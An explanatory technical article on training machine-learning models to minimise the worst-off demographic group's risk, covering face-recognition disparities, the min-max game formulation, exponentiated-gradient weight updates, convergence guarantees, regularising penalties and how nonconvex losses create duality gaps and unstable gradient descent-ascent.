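# Minimising the risk of the worst-off demographic group: training min-max fairness objectives with nonconvex losses

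## What does it mean to minimise the risk of the worst-off group?

Worst-group risk minimisation trains a machine-learning model to make the highest average loss of any demographic group as low as possible. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over everybody in the training data. A small group contributes little to that average, so a model can do well overall and still fail most members of that group. Researchers study the worst-group approach under several names, including minimax group fairness and group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). A maximum over groups is harder to minimise than an average, and harder still when the model is a neural network, so the subject belongs as much to optimisation theory as to the study of fairness.

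In face search, the average error rate can be far below the rate for the worst-off group. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), an evaluation for the UK Home Office, testers ran photographs of 401 recruited subjects through the software that British police use to search custody images. In 3,914 of the searches, the database of about 180,000 images held no picture of the person, so any match was false. The software returned a false match in 2.7% of these searches at a match threshold of 0.8. The rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men.

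Those figures describe the raw output, before any officer looks at it. A false match puts someone in the database at risk, usually someone of the same demographic group as the person in the photograph. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), forces run about 25,000 searches a month over some 19 million images, trained users must check every candidate, and the department has bought a replacement algorithm. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, police inspectors still reported in November 2026 that the algorithm wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often.

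Raising the threshold to 0.9 removed every false match in the test, but the software missed more of the people who were in the database. The share of searches in which it found the right person fell from 99.0% to 91.9%. For Black men the share was 83.0%, the lowest for any combination of ethnicity and sex, although the difference from Black women fell just short of statistical significance. So which group is worst off depends on which type of error one counts.

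The problem extends beyond one product. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, an ongoing comparison by the US standards institute, lists each face-verification algorithm's highest false match rate among groups defined by region of birth, age and sex, and the ratio of that rate to the average. NIST names underrepresentation of a group in the training images as one possible cause. In September, Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that disparities persisted in the institute's latest results.

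### Average loss and worst-group risk

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called its parameters θ. A large network has billions of them. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model does on one example with input x and correct answer y. A simple loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Practitioners mostly train with the cross-entropy instead, because it changes smoothly as θ changes. The cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer.

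Now divide the population into K groups. The group risk is the expected loss on people from one group:

L_k(θ) = E[ℓ(θ; x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from group k.

Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, chooses θ to minimise the mean loss over all the training examples. If group k supplies a share p_k of the data, that mean equals p_1L_1(θ) + … + p_KL_K(θ), with each risk estimated from the group's own examples. A group therefore counts in proportion to its size. The worst-group risk is

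Φ(θ) = max over k of L_k(θ),

and group size does not appear in it at all.

The two criteria can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose group 1 makes up 90% of the data and group 2 the other 10%.

| | Risk, group 1 | Risk, group 2 | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Model B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.205 | 0.25 |

Average-loss training selects Model A, and would select Model B only if group 2 made up more than about 22% of the data. If the loss counts mistakes, then among 1,000 people Model B makes 35 fewer mistakes on the small group and 90 more on the large one, a net increase of 55. Anyone who adopts Φ as the objective accepts such trades in advance, however many mistakes they add for each one they prevent.

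Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained an image classifier in the ordinary way to tell blond from dark hair in celebrity photographs. It classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, but only 41.1% of those in its worst group. The groups were combinations of hair colour and gender, and the smallest, blond men, supplied 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

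### From a maximum over groups to a game

Give each group a weight λ_k, with no weight negative and all of them summing to one. Mathematicians call the set of all such weightings the simplex. For two groups it is a line segment, and for three a triangle, where each corner puts the whole weight on a single group. The weighted risk is

F(θ, λ) = λ_1L_1(θ) + … + λ_KL_K(θ).

Hold the model fixed and the group risks are constants, so F is linear in λ. A weighted average can never exceed the largest number in it, and it equals that number when all the weight sits there. For Model A, moving weight from group 1 to group 2 raises F along a straight line from 0.10 to 0.60, and the peak is at the end of the segment. The largest value of F over the whole simplex is therefore Φ(θ), and minimising worst-group risk becomes

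minimise over θ the maximum over λ of F(θ, λ).

This is the min-max objective. It describes a two-player game in which one player sets θ to lower F and the other sets λ to raise it. Optimisation researchers call θ the primal variable and λ the dual variable. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) describe the second player as nature in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, while Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) describe it as a regulator facing a learner in *Minimax Group Fairness*.

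The rewriting is useful because, once λ is fixed, choosing θ is an ordinary weighted training problem. Average-loss training is the special case where λ_k = p_k. Min-max training also adjusts the K weights in λ while the model trains. Each λ describes a population with its own mix of groups, so a model with low worst-group risk Φ has low average loss in every such population, including mixes quite unlike the training data.

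### Why not equalise the error rates?

A more familiar fairness criterion requires the same error rate in every group. Diana and colleagues show that a minimax model is at least as good for every group as any equal-error model from the same class. The equal-error model's common error rate is also its worst-group error. Since a minimax model has the lowest worst-group error in the class, none of its groups can have an error rate above that common rate.

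If Model B is the minimax solution in the example, then no model of its class gives both groups an equal risk below 0.25. Equalising the risks at 0.25 would add 45 mistakes among the 900 people in group 1 without preventing any in group 2. Diana and colleagues point to software that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of the families concerned are already disadvantaged, so raising one group's error to match another's would not redistribute any benefit from rich to poor.

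This comparison applies only to equal-error models. The majority can do worse under a minimax model than under an average-loss model, as group 1 does when B replaces A. A minimax model may also leave a gap between groups, which will not satisfy someone who objects to the gap itself. Part of that gap, though, may exist because one group's outcomes are intrinsically harder to predict.

People easily confuse minimising the worst-off group's risk with equalising risk across groups. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, trace the worst-off-group idea to the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle aims to improve the position of the least advantaged. But their formula for it minimises the variance of the groups' average utilities, so it equalises them. If utility is minus the loss, that formula would rank a model with a risk of 0.60 for both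 groups above Model B.

Minimax training requires the group of each example, but the finished model does not take it as an input, which matters in fields such as credit and insurance where the law forbids using protected attributes for prediction. The groups may overlap, so one can protect women, Black people and Black women at once. Training a separate model for each group would also minimise the worst-group risk, but then the groups could not overlap and every user would have to declare one. Getting the group labels for training is also difficult. Wang and colleagues note that the EU's data protection regulation restricts the collection of data on racial or ethnic origin.

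Several models can have the same worst-group risk but different average risks. Diana and colleagues therefore propose a relaxed version that minimises the average loss subject to L_k(θ) ≤ γ for every group, where γ is a ceiling set by the user. At the lowest feasible γ, this selects the model with the lowest average loss among those that tie. A slightly higher γ can sometimes give a much lower average. The relaxation is necessary for some error rates, such as the false positive rate. Face-search software that never reports a match has a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it is optimal under the minimax objective even though it can't help the police identify anyone.

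### How the objective developed

Mohri and colleagues arrived at the min-max objective through federated learning, in which many devices, such as phones, train one shared model without pooling their data. Nobody knows beforehand which mix of users will rely on the model, so they minimised the loss under the least favourable mix. They also proposed defining the groups by a protected attribute such as gender or race, and called this approach "good-intent fairness". It corrects bias in the training procedure but not in the data. If women's recorded salaries are unfairly low, a model that predicts salaries accurately for everyone reproduces the unfairness.

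Their paper includes an example showing that more data does not solve the problem. The model cannot distinguish between two groups of equal size. In the first group the correct answer is always 1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal chance. Even with unlimited data, average-loss training assigns probability 3/4 to the answer 1, which gives cross-entropy losses of about 0.29 for the first group and 0.84 for the second. The minimax model assigns 1/2, which gives both groups a loss of about 0.69. This lowers the second group's loss by about 0.14 but raises the first group's by about 0.40.

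Later in 2019 Sagawa and colleagues applied the objective to large neural networks. They took the group DRO setting from Hu and colleagues (2018) and Oren and colleagues (2019), and were mainly concerned with misleading shortcuts, such as a classifier that recognises a waterbird by the water behind it. Fairness researchers arrived at the same formula separately. Diana and colleagues, who credit Martinez and colleagues with first proposing minimax group fairness for classification, added convergence proofs and extended the approach to regression and overlapping groups.

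### Gradients, convex losses and nonconvex losses

We can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which each location is a setting of θ. Training is like crossing this landscape in thick fog, where a walker can feel only the slope underfoot. The slope corresponds to the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each parameter increases. Together these rates give the steepest uphill direction, so the walker steps the opposite way, feels the slope again and repeats. If the landscape is a single bowl, this leads to the bottom from any starting point. In a mountain range, the walker may settle in the first hollow, unable to tell whether there is a deeper valley elsewhere.

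The bowl is convex and the mountain range is nonconvex. Formally, a function f is convex if, for any two settings θ and θ′ and any t between 0 and 1,

f(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) ≤ t f(θ) + (1 − t) f(θ′),

so that the straight line between two points on the surface never dips below it. Squared error in linear regression has this property. So does the maximum of several convex functions, as Mohri and colleagues use in their analysis, and with convex group risks Φ is therefore convex too, though it may have creases.

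The crease is easy to see in a model with a single parameter. Let L_1(θ) = θ² and L_2(θ) = (1 − θ)², again with 90% of the data in group 1. The average loss is lowest at θ = 0.1, where the group risks are 0.01 and 0.81. The worst-group risk is lowest at θ = 0.5, where both risks are 0.25 and the graph of Φ has a V-shaped crease. The group gradients there are 1 and −1, which cancel when each is weighted by one half. For any fixed model, a corner of the simplex is among the best choices of λ, but the solution of this game gives each group a weight of one half.

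Neural networks have nonconvex losses. Swapping two internal units of a network, together with all their connections, leaves its function and loss unchanged. Halfway between the original and swapped parameters, the two units are identical, so the network effectively has one fewer unit, and its loss is usually higher than at either end. The inequality above rules this out for a convex function. The group risks are therefore nonconvex in θ, and in general so is Φ, but F is linear in λ for any model.

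## How are the model and the group weights trained together?

Alternating between refitting the model to the current weights and choosing the worst weights for the new model can fail, even with convex losses. For a fixed model, the worst weights put everything on the group with the highest risk. In the one-parameter example, with risks θ² and (1 − θ)², group 2 is worse off at the average-loss solution, so it gets all the weight. Refitting then gives θ = 1, where group 1 has a risk of 1. All the weight moves to group 1, and refitting gives θ = 0, where group 2 has a risk of 1. The model keeps alternating between 0 and 1 and never reaches the solution, θ = 0.5.

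Practical algorithms avoid the swing by changing the weights gradually. After each change, some refit the model completely, while others take one small gradient step on θ.

### One update of the group weights

Both kinds of algorithm usually change the weights by the same rule, the exponentiated-gradient update. It multiplies each weight by exp(η × the group's loss), where η is a step size, and then divides by the total so that the weights again sum to one:

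λ_k ← λ_k exp(ηL_k) / [λ_1 exp(ηL_1) + … + λ_K exp(ηL_K)].

Suppose that three groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and that η = 1.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | exp(loss) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.333 | 1.221 | 0.407 | 0.236 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.333 | 1.492 | 0.497 | 0.288 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.333 | 2.460 | 0.820 | 0.475 |

The products add up to 1.724, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. The weighted risk F rises from 0.50 to 0.59. If the model stayed fixed, ten such updates would put 99.2% of the weight on group 3. In training, however, group 3's growing weight shifts θ in its favour, so its loss falls. At a solution of the game, all groups that still carry weight have the same loss.

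An ordinary gradient step would add ηL_k to each weight instead of multiplying. In the example this gives 0.533, 0.733 and 1.233, which sum to 2.5, so they must be projected to the nearest point of the simplex, which is 0.033, 0.233 and 0.733. This moves the weights much further than the exponential step does, and any η above 1.11 would have set group 1's weight to zero. The exponential step needs no such projection, because multiplying a positive weight by a positive number can't make it zero or negative. Negative weights would reward the model for raising a group's loss, and they can make a convex training problem nonconvex. Diana and colleagues point out that comparable algorithms for equalising error rates need negative weights, and so can't use exact weighted linear regression.

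The exponential step is also a gradient step of a kind. In *Minimax AUC Fairness*, Yang, Ko and colleagues (2022) describe it as mirror ascent, a gradient method that replaces straight-line distance with a measure suited to the problem. For weights that sum to one, the measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(λ‖λ′) = λ_1 ln(λ_1/λ′_1) + … + λ_K ln(λ_K/λ′_K),

and the updated weights are those that maximise η(λ_1L_1 + … + λ_KL_K) − D_KL(λ‖λ_old). From equal weights to all the weight on one group, the divergence is only ln K. That is 2.1 for eight groups and 4.2 for 64, so the weights never have far to travel even when there are many groups.

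### Refitting the model in every round

MinimaxFair, the main algorithm of Diana and colleagues, starts with each group's weight equal to its share of the data. In each round, the learner finds the model θ_t that minimises the weighted risk F(θ, λ_t). The regulator then measures each group's loss under that model and applies the exponential update to the weights. After T rounds, the algorithm outputs a randomised predictor, which draws one of the T models with equal probability for each prediction.

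In the one-parameter example, the best fit is θ = λ_2. With η = 1, the first five models are θ = 0.100, 0.198, 0.311, 0.397 and 0.447. They approach 0.5 without oscillating, and their worst-group risk falls from 0.81 to 0.31.

Diana and colleagues prove that, for losses between 0 and 1, T = ln K/(2ε²) rounds bring the randomised predictor within ε of the lowest possible worst-group risk. With eight groups, this is 416 rounds for ε = 0.05 and about 10,400 for ε = 0.01. The proof combines two facts. The first concerns the weights alone, and holds for any sequence of models: with η = √(8 ln K/T), every group k satisfies

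mean of L_k(θ_t) ≤ mean of F(θ_t, λ_t) + √(ln K/(2T)),

where the means run over the T rounds. The left side is group k's risk under the randomised predictor. The other fact is that F(θ_t, λ_t) never exceeds the best worst-group risk. The learner's model does at least as well against the weights λ_t as the minimax solution does, and F never exceeds Φ at that solution. Setting √(ln K/(2T)) equal to ε gives the number of rounds.

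This second fact requires an exact weighted fitting routine. If each fit could miss the minimum by δ, the guarantee would weaken from ε to ε + δ, and for a nonconvex loss nobody knows δ. Diana and colleagues had an exact routine for linear regression. For classification, they wanted to minimise the number of mistakes, which is nonconvex, so they trained on a convex substitute and called the algorithm a "principled heuristic" in such cases.

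The bound also depends on the starting weights. The ln K term applies when all groups start with equal weight. If each group instead starts with a weight equal to its share of the data, the standard analysis replaces ln K with ln(1/p), where p is the smallest group's share. This makes the bound larger because small groups, which the method is meant to protect, start furthest from the weight they may need. If the smallest group supplies 1% of the data, the bound for ε = 0.05 rises from 416 rounds to 921.

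Diana and colleagues used MinimaxFair with linear regression to predict violent crime rates in 1,594 US communities, which they grouped by largest racial group. MinimaxFair moved weight from mostly white communities to mostly Black ones, and the overall error rose as the worst group's error fell. By the end, three groups had nearly the same error, just under 0.02, and the mostly white communities had a slightly lower one.

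In the algorithm for the relaxed version, which has a ceiling γ, the weights are added to the group shares, start at zero and need not sum to one. The regulator therefore updates each weight by adding η(L_k − γ) and replacing any negative result with zero. The proven bound is far worse, at (1/ε² + 2K)²/(4ε²) rounds. For eight groups and ε = 0.05 it exceeds 17 million, although this is a worst case and does not predict the running time.

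### Alternating small steps

Nobody can afford to refit a large neural network hundreds of times. The group DRO algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues therefore changes θ and λ together, a little at a time. Each step has three parts:

1. Pick a group k at random, with the same chance for every group, and draw one example (x, y) from it.
2. Multiply λ_k by exp(η_λ ℓ(θ; x, y)), then divide all the weights by their total.
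3. Move the model by θ ← θ − η_θ λ_k ∇ℓ(θ; x, y), where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss in θ.

The step sizes η_λ and η_θ are set separately. The algorithm draws from every group equally often, so a group's influence on θ depends on λ_k, which scales the step, and not on the group's size. Averaged over the random draw, the step follows the direction of the gradient of F, so the update to θ is ordinary stochastic gradient descent on a weighted risk whose weights keep changing.

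In practice, Sagawa and colleagues used minibatches, which are small batches of examples processed together, and added momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. The running time stayed within 5% of ordinary training. An earlier algorithm by Oren and colleagues picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and say their own algorithm is stable because it updates the weights gradually.

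For convex losses they prove a guarantee for the average of the parameter settings that the algorithm visits. After T steps, its expected worst-group risk exceeds the minimum by at most

2K √(10(B_Θ²B_∇² + B_ℓ² ln K)/T),

where B_Θ bounds the size of θ, B_∇ the slope of the loss and B_ℓ the loss itself. Halving the error takes four times as many steps. The factor K in front arises because each step observes one group only. To estimate all K risks without bias from a single example, the proof multiplies the observed loss by K and counts every other group's loss as zero, which makes the estimates K times as large.

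### Why convexity makes the average model good

The guarantee rests on an argument about regret. A player's regret is the average amount by which its choices did worse than the best single choice it could have made throughout, judged with hindsight. Write r_λ for the regret of the weights and r_θ for the regret of the model. Players whose regret shrinks towards zero are called no-regret players, and the exponential update makes the weights one of them: r_λ is at most √(ln K/(2T)) for losses between 0 and 1. Now let θ̄ be the average of the T parameter settings and λ̄ the average of the T weightings. Then

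(1) Φ(θ̄) ≤ max over k of the mean of L_k(θ_t)

(2) = mean of F(θ_t, λ_t) + r_λ

(3) = min over θ of F(θ, λ̄) + r_θ + r_λ

(4) ≤ min over θ of Φ(θ) + r_θ + r_λ.

Lines 2 and 3 follow from the definitions of the two regrets and the linearity of F in λ. Line 4 holds because F never exceeds Φ. So the average model's worst-group risk is within r_θ + r_λ of the best possible, and this gap shrinks to zero as training continues.

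Only line 1 uses convexity, through Jensen's inequality. When the loss is convex, the risk at the average of several parameter settings is no higher than the average of their risks. In the one-parameter example, a randomised predictor that draws from the five models has a worst-group risk of 0.519, compared with 0.503 for the single model with their average parameter, θ̄ = 0.291. MinimaxFair doesn't need line 1 because it outputs the randomised predictor, and its exact fits ensure that r_θ is never positive.

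If the learner takes gradient steps, bounding r_θ also requires convexity, because the proof that gradient descent has low regret relies on a convex function never falling below its tangents. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) state the same two-regret bound for the convex case in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. They treat it only as a guiding principle for the language models they train, whose losses are nonconvex.

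Even in the convex case, the argument applies only to the average of the models, not to the last one. In *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities*, Shen and Kılınç-Karzan (2026) note that the successive settings of plain gradient descent-ascent can cycle around the solution or spiral away from it while their average converges. They prove guarantees for the final model of a more elaborate method and include minimax group fairness among their test problems. However, the average can be worse than a single later model because it includes the poor early ones. In the example, the fifth model has a worst-group risk of 0.305, much lower than the average model's 0.503. For their main comparison of methods, Sagawa and colleagues tested the network from the training epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their convergence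 proof would not cover that network even if its loss were convex.

### Penalties that hold the weights near uniform

If one group stays the worst off, the exponential update gives it more and more of the weight until the others hardly count. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows as the weights move away from uniform. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, write the objective as

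minimise over θ the maximum over λ of F(θ, λ) − ν D(λ),

where ν ≥ 0 sets the strength of the penalty and D measures the distance from equal weights. The minus sign is there because λ maximises. Two standard choices of D are

KL: D(λ) = λ_1 ln(Kλ_1) + … + λ_K ln(Kλ_K),

chi-squared: D(λ) = [(Kλ_1 − 1)² + … + (Kλ_K − 1)²]/K.

The KL and chi-squared penalties are both zero when the group weights are equal. When all the weight is on one of the K groups, the KL penalty is ln K and the chi-squared penalty is K − 1.

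The KL version has an explicit solution. For a given model, the best weights are a softmax of the group risks:

λ*_k = exp(L_k/ν) / [exp(L_1/ν) + … + exp(L_K/ν)].

An identity in *DuetMoE* (2026), a paper on fair medical imaging, proves this in one line. For any weights λ,

F(θ, λ) − ν D_KL(λ‖u) = ν ln Z − ν D_KL(λ‖λ*),

where u stands for equal weights and Z is the mean of exp(L_k/ν) over the groups. Only the last term depends on λ. Since a KL divergence is never negative, and is zero only when its two arguments coincide, the maximum is at λ = λ* and equals ν ln Z. For losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 this gives:

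| ν | Weight, group 1 | Weight, group 2 | Weight, group 3 | Penalised maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.323 | 0.330 | 0.347 | 0.504 |
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.288 | 0.475 | 0.545 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.791 |

As ν grows, the maximum approaches 0.5, the plain average of the three group risks. It approaches the worst-group risk of 0.9 as ν shrinks to zero, and is never more than ν ln K below that risk. The plain average counts every group equally, so it matches average-loss training only when the groups are the same size. Recovering average-loss training exactly requires measuring the divergence from the group shares p_k instead of from equal weights. *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs* (2025) allows for this by penalising divergence from a set of reference weights, and explains the penalty as a way to prevent collapse onto a single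 group.

The row for ν = 1 has the same weights as the single exponential update above. In general, one update from equal weights with step size η solves the penalised problem with ν = 1/η. Repeated updates accumulate, so the plain algorithm acts like a penalty that keeps getting weaker. For example, ten updates with η = 1 and unchanged losses give the weights in the row for ν = 0.1. Computing the softmax afresh at every step avoids this accumulation. *The Devil is in the Dark Pixels* (2026) does this for image denoising, with bands of brightness as the groups and the equivalent of ν = 0.2.

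With the chi-squared penalty the weights depend on the risks along a straight line. As long as no weight reaches zero,

λ_k = 1/K + (L_k − L̄)/(2νK),

where L̄ is the mean of the group risks. For the three losses and ν = 1 this gives 0.283, 0.317 and 0.400. The penalised maximum is then L̄ plus the variance of the group risks divided by 4ν, so a strong chi-squared penalty amounts to minimising the average group risk with a charge for inequality between the groups. Once ν falls to 0.15, group 1 drops out altogether. With the KL penalty, every group keeps some weight at any positive ν.

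*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ For Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) shows how the KL penalty affects the training of a large model. Its groups are four sets of artificial labels for the same speech recordings, so the experiment is evidence about how training works, not about fairness. At one step of a run without the penalty, one group held all the weight even though the four losses were less than 2% apart, between 3.29 and 3.35. In a run with the penalty, losses between 3.41 and 3.58 gave weights between 0.23 and 0.28, which match the softmax for ν = 1. Across five languages, the finished speech recognisers had an average word error rate of 8.9% with fixed equal weights, 9.1% with the pure worst-group objective (unpenalised group DRO) and 8.4% with the penalty at ν = 1.

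### Noisy losses and collapsing weights

When a neural network is trained, the group weights are updated using minibatch estimates of the group risks. In the celebrity photographs that Sagawa and colleagues used, blond men make up 0.85% of the training images. A random minibatch of 128 images would contain about one of them on average, and a third of minibatches would contain none. A single unusual photograph could therefore greatly change the group's estimated risk. Training on whichever group has the highest minibatch loss would work poorly, because the maximum of several noisy estimates is too high on average and tends to come from the noisiest group. Exponential updates with a small η work better because the logarithm of each weight adds up the losses of many steps, so independent errors partly cancel.

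Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm draws training examples from all groups equally often. Yang and colleagues divide the data by group and label and draw from every part for each minibatch, so that every group is included and the loss estimates stay unbiased.

Without such sampling, a rare group's weight can shrink just because a minibatch contains none of its members. In *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026) train a model to recognise lung disease in CT scans, with eight groups formed from gender and diagnosis. Their update counts an absent group's loss as zero, so that group's weight shrinks when the weights are rescaled. Only five of the 734 training scans show women with squamous cell carcinoma. If the minibatches of eight scans are drawn at random, about one minibatch in 19 contains such a scan. A loss of 2 in this group would then raise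 its weight more slowly than a loss of 0.2 would in a group that appears in every minibatch.

Two other methods from 2026 keep a running record of each group's loss. Panaganti and colleagues train language models on mathematics problems and use a moving average of the mean loss in each group, partly so that a group does not get a high weight just because it is common. On the MATH benchmark, the success rate in the worst group was 33.9% with ordinary training. A more standard form of group DRO raised it to 37.7%, but its weights became concentrated on about 12 groups. With the moving average, the weights stayed spread over about 24 groups and the rate reached 39.6%.

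*STaR-DRO* (Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes language models to label messages between patients and clinicians, with types of message as the groups. It smooths the group losses with a moving average, and a group that is missing from a minibatch keeps its last value. It replaces the KL divergence in the weight update with a measure based on Tsallis entropy, which allows weights of exactly zero. Even if the weights collapse onto one group, the others still count in training, because each group's loss is multiplied by a number between 1 and a ceiling U rather than by the weight itself. This multiplier rises above 1 only when the group's weight is above the uniform level 1/K, where K is the number of groups. With nine groups and U = 10, a group that holds half the weight gets a multiplier of about 5.8, and a group with no weight gets 1. The model therefore trains on a blend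 of average loss and worst-group risk.

In tests of STaR-DRO on four Llama models, standard group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on the three smaller models, by an average of 1.9 F1 points for the main labels. F1 combines the share of predicted labels that are right with the share of true labels found. STaR-DRO improved on ordinary fine-tuning for all four models, by an average of 1.1 points. Its smoothing does not fully solve the problem of absent groups. Under the published equations, a group missing from a minibatch contributes nothing to that step's update, so it still loses weight to the groups that are present, although the minimum multiplier of 1 limits the harm.

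Johnny and colleagues address collapse with a KL penalty of strength α. They report the best results at α = 0.5, with an F1 score averaged over men and women of 0.815, against 0.804 without the penalty. But in their published equations, α does not appear in the weight update, and the penalty is in the model's training loss, where it does not affect the gradient because it does not depend on θ. Unless their code differs from those equations, runs with different values of α differ only by chance. The other scores are consistent with this explanation. They were 0.759 for α = 0.1 and 0.787 for both 0.3 and 1.0, which shows no steady trend, and the validation set had only 155 scans.

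## What goes wrong when the loss is not convex?

First, even with fixed group weights, gradient steps may never find the parameters with the lowest weighted risk. Second, the single model with the lowest worst-group risk may not minimise the weighted risk for any set of weights, in which case even a perfect fitting routine will not find it. Third, Φ has kinks where the worst group changes, so its slope need not shrink near a minimum. Convex losses remove the first two problems but not the third.

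### Two groups and one parameter

In the following example fitting is trivial, so any failure must have another cause. Let θ lie between 0 and 1, and let groups A and B have the risks

L_A(θ) = 2θ − θ², L_B(θ) = 1 − θ².

| θ | Risk, group A | Risk, group B | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.4375 | 0.9375 |
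| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The best single model is θ = 1/2, with a worst-group risk of 0.75. Both risks are concave, which means that their graphs bend like an arch instead of a bowl. Write λ for the weight on group A, so that group B has the weight 1 − λ. The weighted risk is then

F(θ, λ) = 1 − λ + 2λθ − θ².

This weighted loss is also an arch for every λ, so its lowest point is always at one end. It equals 1 − λ at θ = 0 and λ at θ = 1. A learner that fits the model exactly chooses θ = 0 when group A has more than half the weight and θ = 1 when it has less. No weights lead to θ = 1/2, which is the top of the arch when the weights are equal.

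### The duality gap

In the min-max objective, the learner chooses a model and the weights then shift to the worst group. Now reverse the order, so that the weights come first and the learner picks the best model for them. The learner's weighted risk is the smaller of λ and 1 − λ, which is at most 0.5. The difference between the two values is the duality gap:

(min over θ of max over λ of F) − (max over λ of min over θ of F) = 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25.

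The gap is never negative, because choosing second is an advantage. It is zero when the risks are convex, as the regret argument in the previous section in effect proves.

When the gap is zero, an algorithm can check how close its model is to the best one. For any weights λ, the lowest value of F(θ, λ) over θ is a lower bound on the worst-group risk of every model. A model whose worst-group risk is within 0.01 of that bound is therefore within 0.01 of the best. In the example, the highest bound that any weights give is 0.5, and the best model's worst-group risk is 0.25 above it, so the bound can't show that no single model does better.

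In this example, a randomised predictor can achieve a lower worst-group risk than any single model. If a fair coin toss selects either θ = 0 or θ = 1 for each prediction, each group has an expected loss of 0.5. On a plot with group A's risk on one axis and group B's on the other, the single models trace a curve from (0, 1) to (1, 0) that bulges away from the origin and passes through (0.75, 0.75). Mixtures of the two end models fill the straight line between the same endpoints, which passes through (0.5, 0.5). By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the best randomised predictor attains the weights-first value in general, so the duality gap equals the amount by which randomisation can lower the worst-group risk.

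MinimaxFair, which refits the model in every round, works well on this example. If it starts with a weight of 0.6 on group A and η = 1, the first fit is θ = 0, which lowers group A's weight to 0.36. The second fit is θ = 1, which raises the weight back to 0.6, and the cycle repeats. The output is the fair coin toss between θ = 0 and θ = 1, so each group's expected loss is 0.5, below the guaranteed bound of 0.75.

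The fits need not be exact either. In *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017) assume a fitting routine that always returns a predictor whose weighted risk is at most α times the minimum. They prove that after T rounds the randomised predictor's worst-group risk is at most α times that of the best randomised predictor, plus √(2 ln K/T). For a neural network, α is unknown, like the fitting error δ in the previous section.

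Chen and colleagues also measured how much worse a single solution can be than a randomised one. Their task was to choose a few people in a network to start spreading a message, so that it would reach many others under each of several patterns of spread. On two problems built on a Wikipedia network, the best single choice that their algorithm generated had 99.5% and 85.5% of the randomised solution's worst-case reach. On a small artificial network it had only 50.9%. The true gaps may be smaller, because there may be a better single choice that the algorithm never generated.

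The gap can also shrink as the class of models grows. *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes* (2026) proves that the gap is zero for certain kernel-based function classes, which are rich enough to approximate any function in a much larger space. This result applies to the whole class with unlimited data. It does not provide a method for finding the right function, and a network of fixed size may not be rich enough.

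### Why gradient descent-ascent leaves the solution

Suppose that training starts close to the best single model, with nearly equal weights. Let u and v be the distances of θ and λ from 1/2, and let c be the speed of the weights relative to the model, which is the ratio of the two step sizes. The gradient of F is 2λ − 2θ in the model and 2θ − 1 in the weight. For small steps, u and v therefore change at the rates

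u′ = 2u − 2v, v′ = 2cu.

The coefficients form a matrix with rows (2, −2) and (2c, 0). Its eigenvalues, 1 ± √(1 − 4c), determine whether small deviations grow or shrink. They add up to the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, which is 2 for every c, so no choice of step sizes can make both eigenvalues negative. For c above 1/4 the path spirals outwards, and for smaller c it moves away without circling. The term 2u causes this because it comes from the arch, where the downhill direction leads further away once θ is off centre.

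The table shows a run with c = 1 and step size 0.1, in which each step updates λ first. θ and λ stay between 0 and 1.

| Step | θ | λ (weight on A) | Worst-group risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.520 | 0.500 | 0.770 |
| 12 | 0.498 | 0.559 | 0.752 |
| 24 | 0.328 | 0.348 | 0.893 |
| 31 | 0.532 | 0.177 | 0.781 |
| 37 | 1.000 | 0.460 | 1.000 |
| 43 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The run ends at the worst possible model for group A, with all the weight on group A. It stays there because the gradient of group A's risk is zero at θ = 1, the top of that group's arch. An exact refit would move to the better model at the far end, θ = 0, but a gradient step depends only on the gradient at the current θ.

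Updating the weights faster helps only partly. If the weights take plain gradient steps, as in the table, the path settles into a loop around the solution when c is above about 3. θ swings between about 0.29 and 0.71 at c = 10, and between about 0.45 and 0.55 at c = 100. The exponential update of group DRO produces no such loop, because a closed loop would have to enclose a region of constant area, and the motion steadily enlarges every region of the plane with coordinates θ and ln(λ/(1 − λ)). For small steps, the path instead ends at θ = 0 or θ = 1 for every c.

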